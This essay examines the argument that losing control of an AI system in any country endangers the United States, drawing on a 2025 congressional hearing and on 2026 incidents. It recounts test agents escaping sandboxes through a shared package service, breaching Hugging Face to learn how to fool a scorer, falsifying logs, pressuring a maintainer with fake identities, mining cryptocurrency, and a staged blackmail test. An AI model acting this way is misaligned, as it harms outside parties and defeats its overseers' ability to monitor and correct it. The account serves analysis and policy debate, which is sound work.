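# The argument that a loss of AI control anywhere endangers the United States

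## The argument, its terms and its premises

The shared-vulnerability argument is the claim that loss of control of a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) system in any country endangers the United States. Its supporters include members of Congress, AI researchers and former officials. They often compare such a loss of control to pandemics, nuclear accidents and computer worms, all of which can harm people far from where they start. Most American debate about AI and China concerns which country will lead, but if the argument is right, leading would not remove this danger. Critics answer that some countries are more likely than others to lose control, or that the United States has little power over what happens in a foreign laboratory. People who accept the argument disagree about what to do. Some want talks with China, some want tighter limits on chip sales, and some would threaten to sabotage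 a rival's project.

### The hearing of 25 June 2025

Members of Congress put the argument on the record at a hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, transcribed in *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). The hearing was subtitled "Why U.S. AI Must Lead", and the chairman, John Moolenaar, opened it by speaking of a new Cold War with AI at its centre. The witnesses were Thomas Mahnken, who heads the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank; Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

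Late in the session Representative Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether Americans should worry that China or Russia might lose control of their advanced systems, and whether that could have global consequences "regardless of whether we get our own houses into order." She then asked whether "a loss of control by any nation-state, including our own" might give rise to an independent AI actor that the whole world would have to contend with. Her time had run out, so she asked the witnesses to reply in writing, and the chairman agreed.

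In his public written replies, *Questions for the Record*, Clark (2025) answered Representatives Seth Moulton and Haley Stevens on military norms, export controls and the testing of Chinese models, but the document contains no answer to Tokuda. No reply from Beall or Mahnken appears to be public, though either may have sent one to the committee.

Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, had already come close to the same idea. He said that AI should not be released until people know it is safe, "whether it is American AI or Chinese AI". He was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require the most capable systems to follow human values and the laws that bind humans. In the same speech he warned that China would use such systems to surveil and suppress Americans, and he announced a bill to keep Chinese and Russian models out of the federal government. These positions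 are consistent, because a person can think an uncontrolled system is dangerous whoever built it and still care a great deal about who holds a controlled one.

Beall told the committee that the United States is in two races with China. The first is for commercial dominance, by which he meant an economic, military and geopolitical edge, and is old great-power politics with new tools. The second is the race toward artificial superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time" because people might lose control of very advanced systems. He wanted America to win the commercial race outright. For the race to superintelligence, he recommended a classified government programme to measure loss-of-control risk and, if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, a narrow dialogue with China about guardrails that each side could verify.

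Beall did not separate the two races clearly. He said a crisis could follow if any nation built superintelligence, "particularly a hostile" one, and he spoke of systems "in the wrong hands and without guardrails." That phrase combines the problem of who gives the orders with the problem of missing guardrails, which remains even when everyone giving orders means well. The analyst Peter Wildeford, quoted at length in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions* (2025), read Beall's race against time as the risk that any nation developing superintelligence could lose control of it. This reading is the one relevant to the shared-vulnerability argument, though it makes a clearer distinction than Beall's testimony did.

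Clark and Tokuda could agree on the danger of an uncontrolled AI system and still disagree about where to expect one. Clark described a test in which Anthropic's staff had Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company and let it read emails implying that it would soon be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some runs the model tried to blackmail the executive. Clark added that models from every major laboratory behave similarly in tests, which supports the idea that the problem is not specific to one country. Yet he concluded, "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China." He told Representative Neal Dunn that American companies publish their safety research, whereas Americans would not know if the same behaviour appeared in a Chinese model.

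Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, a newsletter account published at the time of the hearing, said the members' grasp of these risks would have been unthinkable only months earlier, but acknowledged that the main theme was beating China. The transcript supports both points. Tokuda's question took up the last minute of her five-minute turn, and she spent the rest on agency budgets and energy.

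### The basic terms

The *weights* are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model, so the same model can operate in two countries at once, and a developer who loses a copy cannot take it back. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download. An *agent* is an AI model set to pursue a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Unlike a chatbot that only writes text for a reader to act on, an agent can act directly, within whatever access its users grant.

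A *frontier laboratory* is an organisation that trains models at or near the highest level of ability reached so far. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people can. Krishnamoorthi's definition at the hearing included the ability to act without human intervention, which is a separate property because a very able system might do nothing until asked. *Superintelligence* is AI far beyond human ability at nearly all tasks. Since September 2026 the US administration has also used "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, so the phrase may refer to much more ordinary systems in official US documents after that date.

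The *country of origin* is the country whose laboratory built the system or was running it when control failed. These are usually the same country, but they differ when, for example, an American firm downloads a Chinese open-weight model and loses control of an agent built on it.

### What counts as loss of control

*Loss of control* means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot promptly stop or correct it. Both conditions are necessary. If a system misbehaves but its operators can promptly switch it off, it has malfunctioned, but they have kept control. The term also excludes a system that does exactly what its owners want but that nobody could switch off, which is a different concern.

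No single definition of loss of control is generally accepted. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect such events, quotes a policy practitioner who said the term covers a "very wide spectrum". Taken literally, the term would include a chatbot that gets round one of its own guardrails. Older writing on AI safety treated control as a threshold that a sufficiently capable system either crosses or does not, while more recent work treats it as a matter of degree. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, uses warning levels from 0 to 5 and defines loss of control by whether the operator can still prevent unwanted outcomes or return the system to an earlier safe state.

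More than 100 experts contributed to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science, and the governments that nominated its advisory panel include China but not the United States. The report counts a scenario as loss of control only if nobody controls the general-purpose AI involved and getting control back would be "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition referred instead to "no clear path to regaining control", which left it unclear whether a disaster that people could end at enormous expense would count. The new wording plainly includes such a disaster. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency response plan on the distinction between extremely costly and impossible recovery, and notes that even an impossible recovery need not mean human extinction.

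The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a much lower bar. It refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, used a real case to compare this wording with the 2025 international one. A coding agent had wiped a company's entire production database after its user told it to make no changes. The European wording could cover the episode because the user had failed to direct the agent reliably, but the international wording could not, because control was easy to regain. The definition in a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is wider still and includes a system that operates beyond the scope its designers intended. A claim that loss of control "has already happened" or "has never happened" may therefore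 be true under one of these definitions and false under another.

To bring some order to this, Stix and colleagues sorted events by severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. They arrived at three degrees:

| Degree | Harm | Can people contain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, below about $1.4 billion | Yes, fairly easily |
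| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering, above that figure | Yes, with difficulty and perhaps at great cost |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal, such as human extinction | No; the harm is permanent |

The dollar figure comes from a 2011 federal homeland-security risk assessment, which set $1 billion in economic losses as the threshold for a cyberattack against data to count as a national-level event. Stix and colleagues adjusted that sum for inflation. By this measure, the wiped database would be a Deviation at most. The shared-vulnerability argument concerns the Bounded and Strict degrees, since no one supposes that a deleted database in Shenzhen endangers the United States.

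The literature behind these categories is thin. The researchers reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, of which only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. The estimates ran from about $30 billion to $550 trillion, so all 12 scenarios lie above the Deviation line. Four of them ended in human extinction. Because persistence was hard to price separately, the researchers used one damage figure for both severity and persistence, so their chart cannot show a catastrophe that is severe but brief. They also note that most of this literature assumes the scenario happens in the United States, and they assumed the same where a source left the place unclear. Their estimates are therefore some evidence of how bad a disaster in the United States might be, but not evidence that a disaster starting abroad would reach it.

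Loss of control can also be divided into passive and active kinds. In *passive* loss of control, people hand important decisions to AI systems because competitors do the same or because they trust the results, and eventually they cannot take those decisions back. In *active* loss of control, a system behaves in ways that evade or oppose human oversight. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) covers only active cases that no human intended, and in particular systems that seek power, but acknowledges that a merely unpredictable system could also escape control. Most versions of the shared-vulnerability argument concern active loss of control. The passive kind can also spread between countries through commercial and military competition, but each country would be making its own choices, and a government could in principle refuse to hand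 over decisions.

Three neighbouring problems are easy to confuse with loss of control, and different remedies suit them.

*Misuse* occurs when people direct an AI system to do harm. Clark reported that a 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek refused only 4 of 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons, while two Claude models refused 13 and 12. If someone built a weapon with those answers, the system would have done what its user asked. Much of the evidence that witnesses gave about Chinese models at the hearing concerned misuse and bears only indirectly on Tokuda's question.

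*Theft* changes who controls a model without removing control altogether. If a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of an American model and runs them on its own computers, the developer has lost its secret, but the service controls the copy. Control would be lost if the model itself, against its developer's wishes, copied its weights to outside computers that the developer couldn't reach.

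*Ordinary malfunction* is error that the people in charge can find and fix. AI systems have had trouble counting the objects in a picture, so one that checks warehouse photographs might report 40 crates where there are 50. A clerk can correct the error by recounting the crates, and no one has lost control of the system. Bengio and colleagues classify both unreliability and loss of control as malfunctions and cover malicious use in a separate chapter, which is consistent with the usage here.

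Deliberate release is hard to classify as either misuse or loss of control. In 2023 someone set up an agent called ChaosGPT with instructions to cause harm, but it achieved nothing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, count the release of a more capable agent of that kind as a loss of control, because no one could call it back. Such an event is more clearly described as misuse that could become loss of control. The distinction matters in practice because screening customers might prevent a deliberate release but would do nothing about a system that escaped from a careful laboratory.

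### The argument in numbered premises

Supporters rarely set the argument out in full. It needs three premises:

1. Some laboratory could lose control of an AI system able to do great harm.
2. The harm would cross borders.
3. The United States could not keep the harm out by its own means.

Therefore loss of control anywhere endangers Americans.

The first premise combines two claims that people often conflate: that control could fail, and that the system could then do great harm. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) says writers tend to jump from losing control of an AI system to losing the human ability to shape events, without explaining how one would lead to the other. The criticism is fair, because what a system could do depends on its surroundings as well as its intelligence. Bengio and colleagues list as factors the importance of the systems it touches, the channels through which it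 can act and the permissions it holds. An agent with access to cloud-computing services, for example, has opportunities to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks. But *Reframing AI Loss of Control* also argues that humans can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining control of anything, so doubting that machines could rule the world is not enough to refute the first premise.

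The second premise is that the harms from a runaway system would cross borders. Some harms might stay where they began, for instance if the system wrecked the factory or power network it was supposed to run. Others might spread through computer networks, financial markets or living organisms. The premise is more accurate if "would" is taken to mean "would probably" or "would often enough to matter", since an argument about danger needs more than a bare possibility but does not need certainty.

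The third premise is that American defences could not absorb the effects of a loss of control abroad. This could be false even if the first two premises were true. If American networks, hospitals and AI-assisted defenders could withstand whatever reached them, a tragedy in another country would be only a nuisance in the United States. Tokuda assumed they could not, at least for the sake of the question, in speaking of getting "our own houses into order".

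Together the premises work like a chain of probabilities. For a laboratory in some foreign country, the danger to Americans is roughly

P(control fails there) × P(the harm crosses, if control fails) × P(American defences fail, if the harm crosses).

For an American laboratory, the middle term is 1 because the harm starts in the United States. Supporters say no term is small enough to ignore, while critics usually dispute one of them.

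Supporters think that domestic safety is not enough, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose, for illustration, that ten laboratories around the world each have a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic failure in a given year, that the failures are independent, and that every failure would reach the United States. The chance of at least one failure that year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent. Making one laboratory perfectly safe lowers it only to about 8.6 per cent. The extreme form of this is a *weakest-link problem*, in which everyone's safety depends on the least careful participant. The argument is weaker if foreign failures rarely reach the United States. If only one in twenty would do Americans any harm, most of the risk would come from American laboratories, and domestic rules would do a great deal to reduce it.

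The first three premises describe a danger, and no foreign policy follows from them. For that the argument needs a fourth:

4. American action can change the odds abroad.

The fourth premise is hard to establish, though it is easily taken for granted. Beall assumed that Washington could offer Beijing a verifiable bargain. Clark assumed that export controls on chips could slow laboratories whose safety practices he distrusted. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to deter reckless projects by threatening to disable them. All three proposals rely on the premise, but they cannot all be right about how American action would change the odds. American action might also worsen the odds. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a close race would accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control rather than fall behind. If they are right, a policy that intensifies the race could raise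 the danger in both countries.

If only the fourth premise is false, Americans could still make their own laboratories safer and prepare to limit the damage, but the argument would give them no reason to expect much from diplomacy or pressure.

### A weak reading and a strong one

"Whatever the system's origin" can mean two things. On the weak reading, a loss of control in any country with a frontier laboratory, including the United States, could seriously harm Americans. On the strong reading, a failure would be equally likely and equally bad for Americans whether it happened in Beijing, London or San Francisco.

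The weak reading is much easier to defend, and most careful statements of the argument go no further. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang write that if a state "inadvertently loses control of its AI, it jeopardizes the security of all states". This describes what would follow from a loss of control and leaves open where one is most likely. They do think it matters which state builds the AI, because they say that a state that built a highly capable AI and kept control of it would gain from it and threaten the survival of its rivals.

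The paper supports the second premise mostly with a scenario. An escaped system copies itself into scattered data centres, funds itself with stolen money, takes over household and factory robots, and uses them to spread biological weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a simplified baseline. The scenario shows that a cross-border catastrophe is conceivable, but not how likely one is, and each step needs its own evidence.

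Mowshowitz holds a version of the weak reading in which the country that builds the AI still affects the risk. He thinks everyone loses by default if anyone builds superintelligence soon, even if America gets there first, and that this is "even more likely" if China does. Clark's testimony gives the country of origin more weight still. Both positions are compatible with the claim that a foreign failure would hurt Americans, but they conflict with the strong reading.

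The strong reading could fail at any term in the chain. Laboratories may differ in how carefully they work and how closely they are watched. Distance, language and separate networks may slow some harms. A government may learn of a domestic accident within the hour, but of a foreign one only when the news reports it. The differences could also cancel out. If a foreign laboratory were twice as likely as an American one to fail, but only half of its failures would reach the United States, the two would pose the same risk to Americans, other things being equal. The risks would be equal by coincidence and for different reasons, so their equality would not show that the same policy suits both.

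People who make this argument in public seldom say which reading they mean. The weak reading is enough to support a bill that requires the same safety test for every model. Someone who argues that it does not matter who builds superintelligence first needs something close to the strong reading, and must also explain why control by one government would be no worse than control by another.

### Four questions for any comparison

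Public versions of the argument rely heavily on comparisons. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling on the world to treat the prevention of human extinction by AI as a priority, like the prevention of pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The signatories ranked AI with those dangers in importance. Later speakers have used the same pairing to suggest that AI would behave like a pathogen or a damaged reactor. That claim goes beyond the statement, which does not compare AI's spread to that of a virus and refers to nuclear war, which governments choose, rather than to nuclear accidents.

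Four questions help to judge it.

Dangers that cross borders differ in what travels. A virus makes more of itself in each new host, while a reactor releases a finite stock of radioactive material. A loss of AI control might spread through a copy of the weights, a stream of commands from a machine that never moves, or a physical product such as a pathogen. These would cross a border by different routes, and a defence against one may be useless against another.

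A copied AI model can run only on sufficiently powerful computers, and those computers have owners. This limits its spread, as immunity slows an epidemic and dilution weakens a plume of fallout. How serious this obstacle is depends on how much hardware the model requires and how well the owners guard their computers.

The people closest to a loss of control are usually the first to see it, and they may have reasons to keep quiet. Who sees it first determines how much warning other countries get, and whether *incident notification*, a duty or arrangement to tell other governments promptly about a dangerous event, would give them any time to act.

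If only the laboratory that lost control of an AI, or that laboratory's government, can stop it, Americans depend on foreign competence and goodwill. But if any country can protect itself from the AI, as a firm protects itself from a worm by patching its software, the third premise is doubtful.

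## Whether a laboratory could lose control, and in which country

Until the summer of 2026, supporters of the first premise had little evidence except staged tests, such as the one in which Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail a fictional executive. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute then disclosed that agents in their own tests had also acted against outsiders. These events are good evidence that control can fail, weaker evidence that a failure could do great harm, and still weaker evidence about which country is most likely to have a serious one.

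### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a given program to retrieve a hidden string of text, the "flag". To measure the most its models could do, the company switched off safeguards that block hacking in its public products. The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model of similar size, which drove most of the attack. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release it. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access, and had no permission to contact the others. However, the sandboxes were connected to an internal service that supplied software packages.

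In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI traced the incident to training runs in May. On 12 May an agent that could not reach a file it needed left a note in the package service asking other agents for it. Others found the note, added their own, and began using the service as a message board. By 26 May agents had found a way to reach the internet through the same service. An internal team noticed some of this at the time, but the leaders who later handled the incident did not know about the message board or understand what it meant.

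A clearer warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the board to move through the network. On-call staff decided the run did not need to stop, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). By 4 July the agents' traffic had knocked out the package service. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the security holes it knew about and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. On 8 July agents found another way to leave messages and reached the internet again.

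On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the public internet and posted them on the board. Between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents used stolen access and previously unknown flaws to run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They took more credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

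*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and looked mainly at the week of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their account, but the investigators wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

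Wijk and colleagues also corrected the first explanation of the agents' motive. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) admitted its part in the incident and described the models as searching Hugging Face's database for test solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of meeting on the board, the agents could already produce the flag for any task. But the agents had inferred from the benchmark's published paper that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

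Impossible tasks contributed a lot to the attack. The ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds, and a few left. One paused over the risk of unauthorised harm, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack quickly joined in.

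Hugging Face suffered most of the harm. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported that an intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no tampering with its public models, and had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI later identified four accounts on four other services that agents had entered. In September, ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* relayed a Reuters finding that OpenAI's agents had also left messages for one another on ten more websites, including a high-school teacher's chemistry site. Leaving these messages was closer to spam than to hacking. From 13 to 19 July, the agents also attacked OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster.

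OpenAI did not know that its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week later, as Forlini (2026) stressed in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data were safe. Two days later, an alert about odd activity inside its network led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July the two companies found they held the same stolen credentials. This was nine days after the break-in began and nearly eight weeks after agents first reached the internet.

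Hugging Face's own staff and detection software, not OpenAI, ended the attack on Hugging Face by catching the intruders and shutting them out. Many of the agents' runs had in any case finished by the morning of 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators that the investigators identified. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation on 19 July and reported that by 23 July it had shut down the research model's family and locked away its weights. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version that was still in light use.

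OpenAI then tightened the isolation of its test sandboxes and cut back their internet access. It now requires automated monitors to read models' written reasoning in every training run or evaluation that involves tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the latest models it meant to deploy, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach, but it improved those monitors with hindsight of the incident.

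### How much control OpenAI lost

The agents plainly acted against OpenAI's intentions. It is less clear whether the company was unable to stop them promptly. On 27 June its staff still had control. They could have ended the run, but they misjudged the situation and chose to let it continue. From 8 to 19 July, nobody with the power to stop the agents knew what the agents were doing, so the company could not stop them. "Loss of control" is a fair description of those eleven days, though the company regained control quickly once the right people looked.

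On Stix and colleagues' scale, this was a Deviation, the mildest degree. Nothing disclosed suggests damage close to $1.4 billion, and OpenAI contained the agents without extraordinary effort. As with the wiped database, the European definition would cover the case, but the international one would not.

The incident was mild partly by luck. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, told Scientific American (*The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*) that OpenAI was fortunate its agents hit another AI company and not ordinary people. Agents that spent a weekend inside a hospital's network might have been just as easy to switch off but might have done far more harm first.

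### A warning, or ordinary negligence

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. Defense One's *July’s breakout at OpenAI was far more complex than initially realized* quotes Cotra as writing that "another jump like this could put us in very dangerous territory."

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, rejected the word "rogue". "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Scientific American. On this view, the agent cheated at its task but did not rebel or pursue a purpose of its own. OpenAI had told the models to hack, removed the safeguards against hacking and set some tasks that may have had no solution.

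Other critics blame the company. Kate Klonick, a law professor, argued in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026) that OpenAI had presented its own control failure as proof of its models' power, so its apology served as an advertisement. She wants compulsory incident reports, independent audits and liability for harm to third parties, and fears that talk of escaping machines will steer Congress toward blunter measures such as the AI Kill Switch Act. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, said in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practice would have prevented the escape. Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, listed the human decisions behind it in The National Interest's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (2026): someone lowered the safety limits, someone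 designed the test environment and someone gave the agents the tool they used to get out.

The evidence published on 26 August strengthens the charge of negligence, because OpenAI had warnings in May and June and did not act on them properly. But it weakens Klonick's claim, made a month earlier, that someone had simply "left the door open", because the agents got out through flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew about. Woodward's reading is also hard to square with the later findings. The agents' task was to exploit particular programs, but hundreds of them worked instead on deceiving the scorer, and some built tools to falsify the logs of their own actions, which is hard to describe as doing what OpenAI had asked.

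Hobbhahn's use of "rogue" seems the most accurate, because the models' behaviour went far beyond what OpenAI intended, whether or not their aims were malicious. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, treats the case as a textbook example of an AI pursuing success at its task by means its makers did not intend. Loss of control does not require malice, and the first premise would hold even if only careless laboratories could lose control of their models. The negligence reading does change the forecast. If ordinary precautions would have stopped these agents, laboratories that adopt them should have fewer such accidents, at least until models can get past those precautions too.

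### The other cases of 2026

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them Claude models broke into the systems of three outside organisations. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real but reasoned that it was not, and published a malicious software package that 15 real computers ran within about an hour. An unreleased research model realised that its target was real and stopped.

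Anthropic judged these cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. That judgement fits the models that had received false information better than it fits Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising the truth. A fourth case, which the AI-assisted search had missed, came to light later. In January, Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its test target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the setup prevented this. It then left the test environment and took over a third party's machine, stopping only when its computing allowance ran out. Anthropic called the incidents serious but said they did not show a new kind of misbehaviour.

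Meta's case resembled Anthropic's. According to *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Meta confirmed that a model under test had exploited a security flaw after Irregular, an outside testing company, mistakenly gave it internet access. The model, Muse Spark 1.1, broke into an organisation that Meta did not name. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) described the American cases as the first publicly confirmed autonomous attacks by frontier models on real people and companies.

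Irregular had also supplied the environment in Anthropic's first three cases. Laboratories that share a contractor can share its mistakes, so their failures tend to occur together, whereas the previous section's illustration of ten laboratories assumed that failures are independent. If each laboratory's failure rate stays the same, this clustering makes both a year with no failures and a year with several failures more likely.

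The British case involved no breakout, because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had deliberately allowed internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cyber challenge, in 10 of which agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst episode, an agent invented several fake identities to pressure the human maintainer of a software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of an alert on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. The models were built in America and were running in a British government laboratory, so either country could be named as the origin of the incident.

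The testers ran all these tests with safeguards off to measure what the underlying models could do. A laboratory that never ran such tests would have avoided these accidents, but it would also have released its models without knowing their limits. A laboratory can therefore have a long list of incidents partly because it tests diligently.

### A Chinese case, and what silence shows

At least one comparable case comes from China. Months before the American disclosures, the developers of ROME, an agent linked to the technology company Alibaba, described unexpected behaviour in a technical paper on its training. Alibaba Cloud's firewall had flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder. The violations kept recurring, and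 when the researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training logs, they found that the agent was responsible. Without being instructed to do either, it had opened a remote connection to an outside computer and diverted some of its processors to mining cryptocurrency.

The team described no attack on another organisation, so this too was at most a Deviation, and milder than the Hugging Face break-in. But it happened during training, without any instruction to hack, so it is harder to dismiss as an artefact of a hacking test. The researchers then collected examples of such failures and trained the agent to avoid them. They also wrote that current models "remain markedly underdeveloped in safety, security, and controllability".

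Their paper is a partial counterexample to Clark's statement to Congress that Americans would not know if worrying behaviour appeared in a Chinese model. Americans could read about this case, but the account fills only a few paragraphs and gives no dates or count of episodes. OpenAI, by contrast, published a detailed chronology and let outsiders read over a thousand transcripts.

No Chinese laboratory is publicly known to have had an incident on the scale of OpenAI's. How reassuring that is depends on how likely such an incident would have been to become public. Suppose an observer starts with a 50 per cent estimate that a given laboratory has had one. The lack of reports should lower that estimate to about 9 per cent if nine in ten incidents become public, but only to about 47 per cent if one in ten does.

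The American cases suggest that an incident may be unlikely to become public even when companies are willing to disclose it. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. Anthropic found its first three cases only after OpenAI's admission prompted it to look, and OpenAI might have taken longer to recognise its own agents if Hugging Face had not published first. A Chinese laboratory could have had a similar incident without knowing it, so its silence is poor evidence that nothing happened. Silence is also poor evidence of concealment, since a laboratory with nothing to report would be silent too.

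### Where a serious loss is likeliest

Where a serious loss of control is most likely depends on who runs the most capable systems and how carefully they run them. American laboratories lead in ability by a few months. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher and author, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its general index of ability. In October, it put the lag at six to seven months in cybersecurity, the skill that mattered most in July.

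Such figures may understate how far behind open models are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. The comparisons also cover only released models, and OpenAI had never meant to release the model that led the attack on Hugging Face. Chinese laboratories may have unreleased models too.

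Even so, the lead is only a matter of months. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. Chinese developers would match it by October or November if they lag by three or four months, and in January or February 2027 if they lag by six or seven. OpenAI itself expects many models from other developers, including open ones, to reach comparable ability soon. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a sign of this in late October, when GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update.

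There is less evidence about how careful the laboratories in each country are. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies on their safety practices. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The Chinese companies Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba got grades in the D range, as did the American companies xAI and Meta. The grades therefore varied about as much among American companies as between the two countries. The graders rely heavily on what companies publish, which counts against a laboratory that doesn't describe the precautions it takes. One of the two companies with a C+ also had the worst known incident seven months later.

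Evidence about which requests a model refuses concerns misuse and does not show whether its developers could lose control of it. A model that refuses few requests may still be easy for its developers to stop. Clark's figures on DeepSeek are evidence of this kind, as is Hugging Face's experience when it tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. Their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, and the company turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model.

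OpenAI, AISI and the Chinese ROME team all discovered their incidents through general network security. None of the three had a monitor watching the agents' behaviour in the runs concerned, so on this point, at least, the Chinese team looks much like the others. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, told Osmonbekov she was "taken aback" by how long the American companies had taken to detect the activity.

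In 2023 Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley argued in *Foreign Affairs* that China was more accident-prone, citing its government's tolerance of technological risk and poor handling of crises rather than data about laboratories. Chinese companies have since come much closer to the frontier, which gives the argument more weight because an accident-prone laboratory matters more when it has powerful systems. Other changes count against the argument, since seventeen Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, Chinese officials now discuss loss of control in public, and the worst documented incident happened at an American company. Critics of China's political system often say that it keeps bad news from those in charge. A similar failure occurred at OpenAI, where a team saw agents using the message board in late May, but the leaders of the response in July did not know about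 it.

None of this refutes Drexel and Kelley's 2023 argument. American laboratories run the strongest models, test them hard and publish more about what goes wrong, so they would have the most known incidents even if they were more careful than laboratories elsewhere. But the first serious case appeared in the United States, and a reader relying on the argument would have expected it in another country.

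For now, a serious loss of control is most likely at a laboratory running the most capable unreleased models with safeguards off, and most of those laboratories are American. This judgement rests on the American lead in capability and would weaken if the gap closed. It is unknown whether a Chinese laboratory with an equally capable system would be more likely to lose control of it, although the published grades give some reason to think so. This is enough to support the weak reading of the shared-vulnerability argument, but not the claim that failure is equally likely everywhere.

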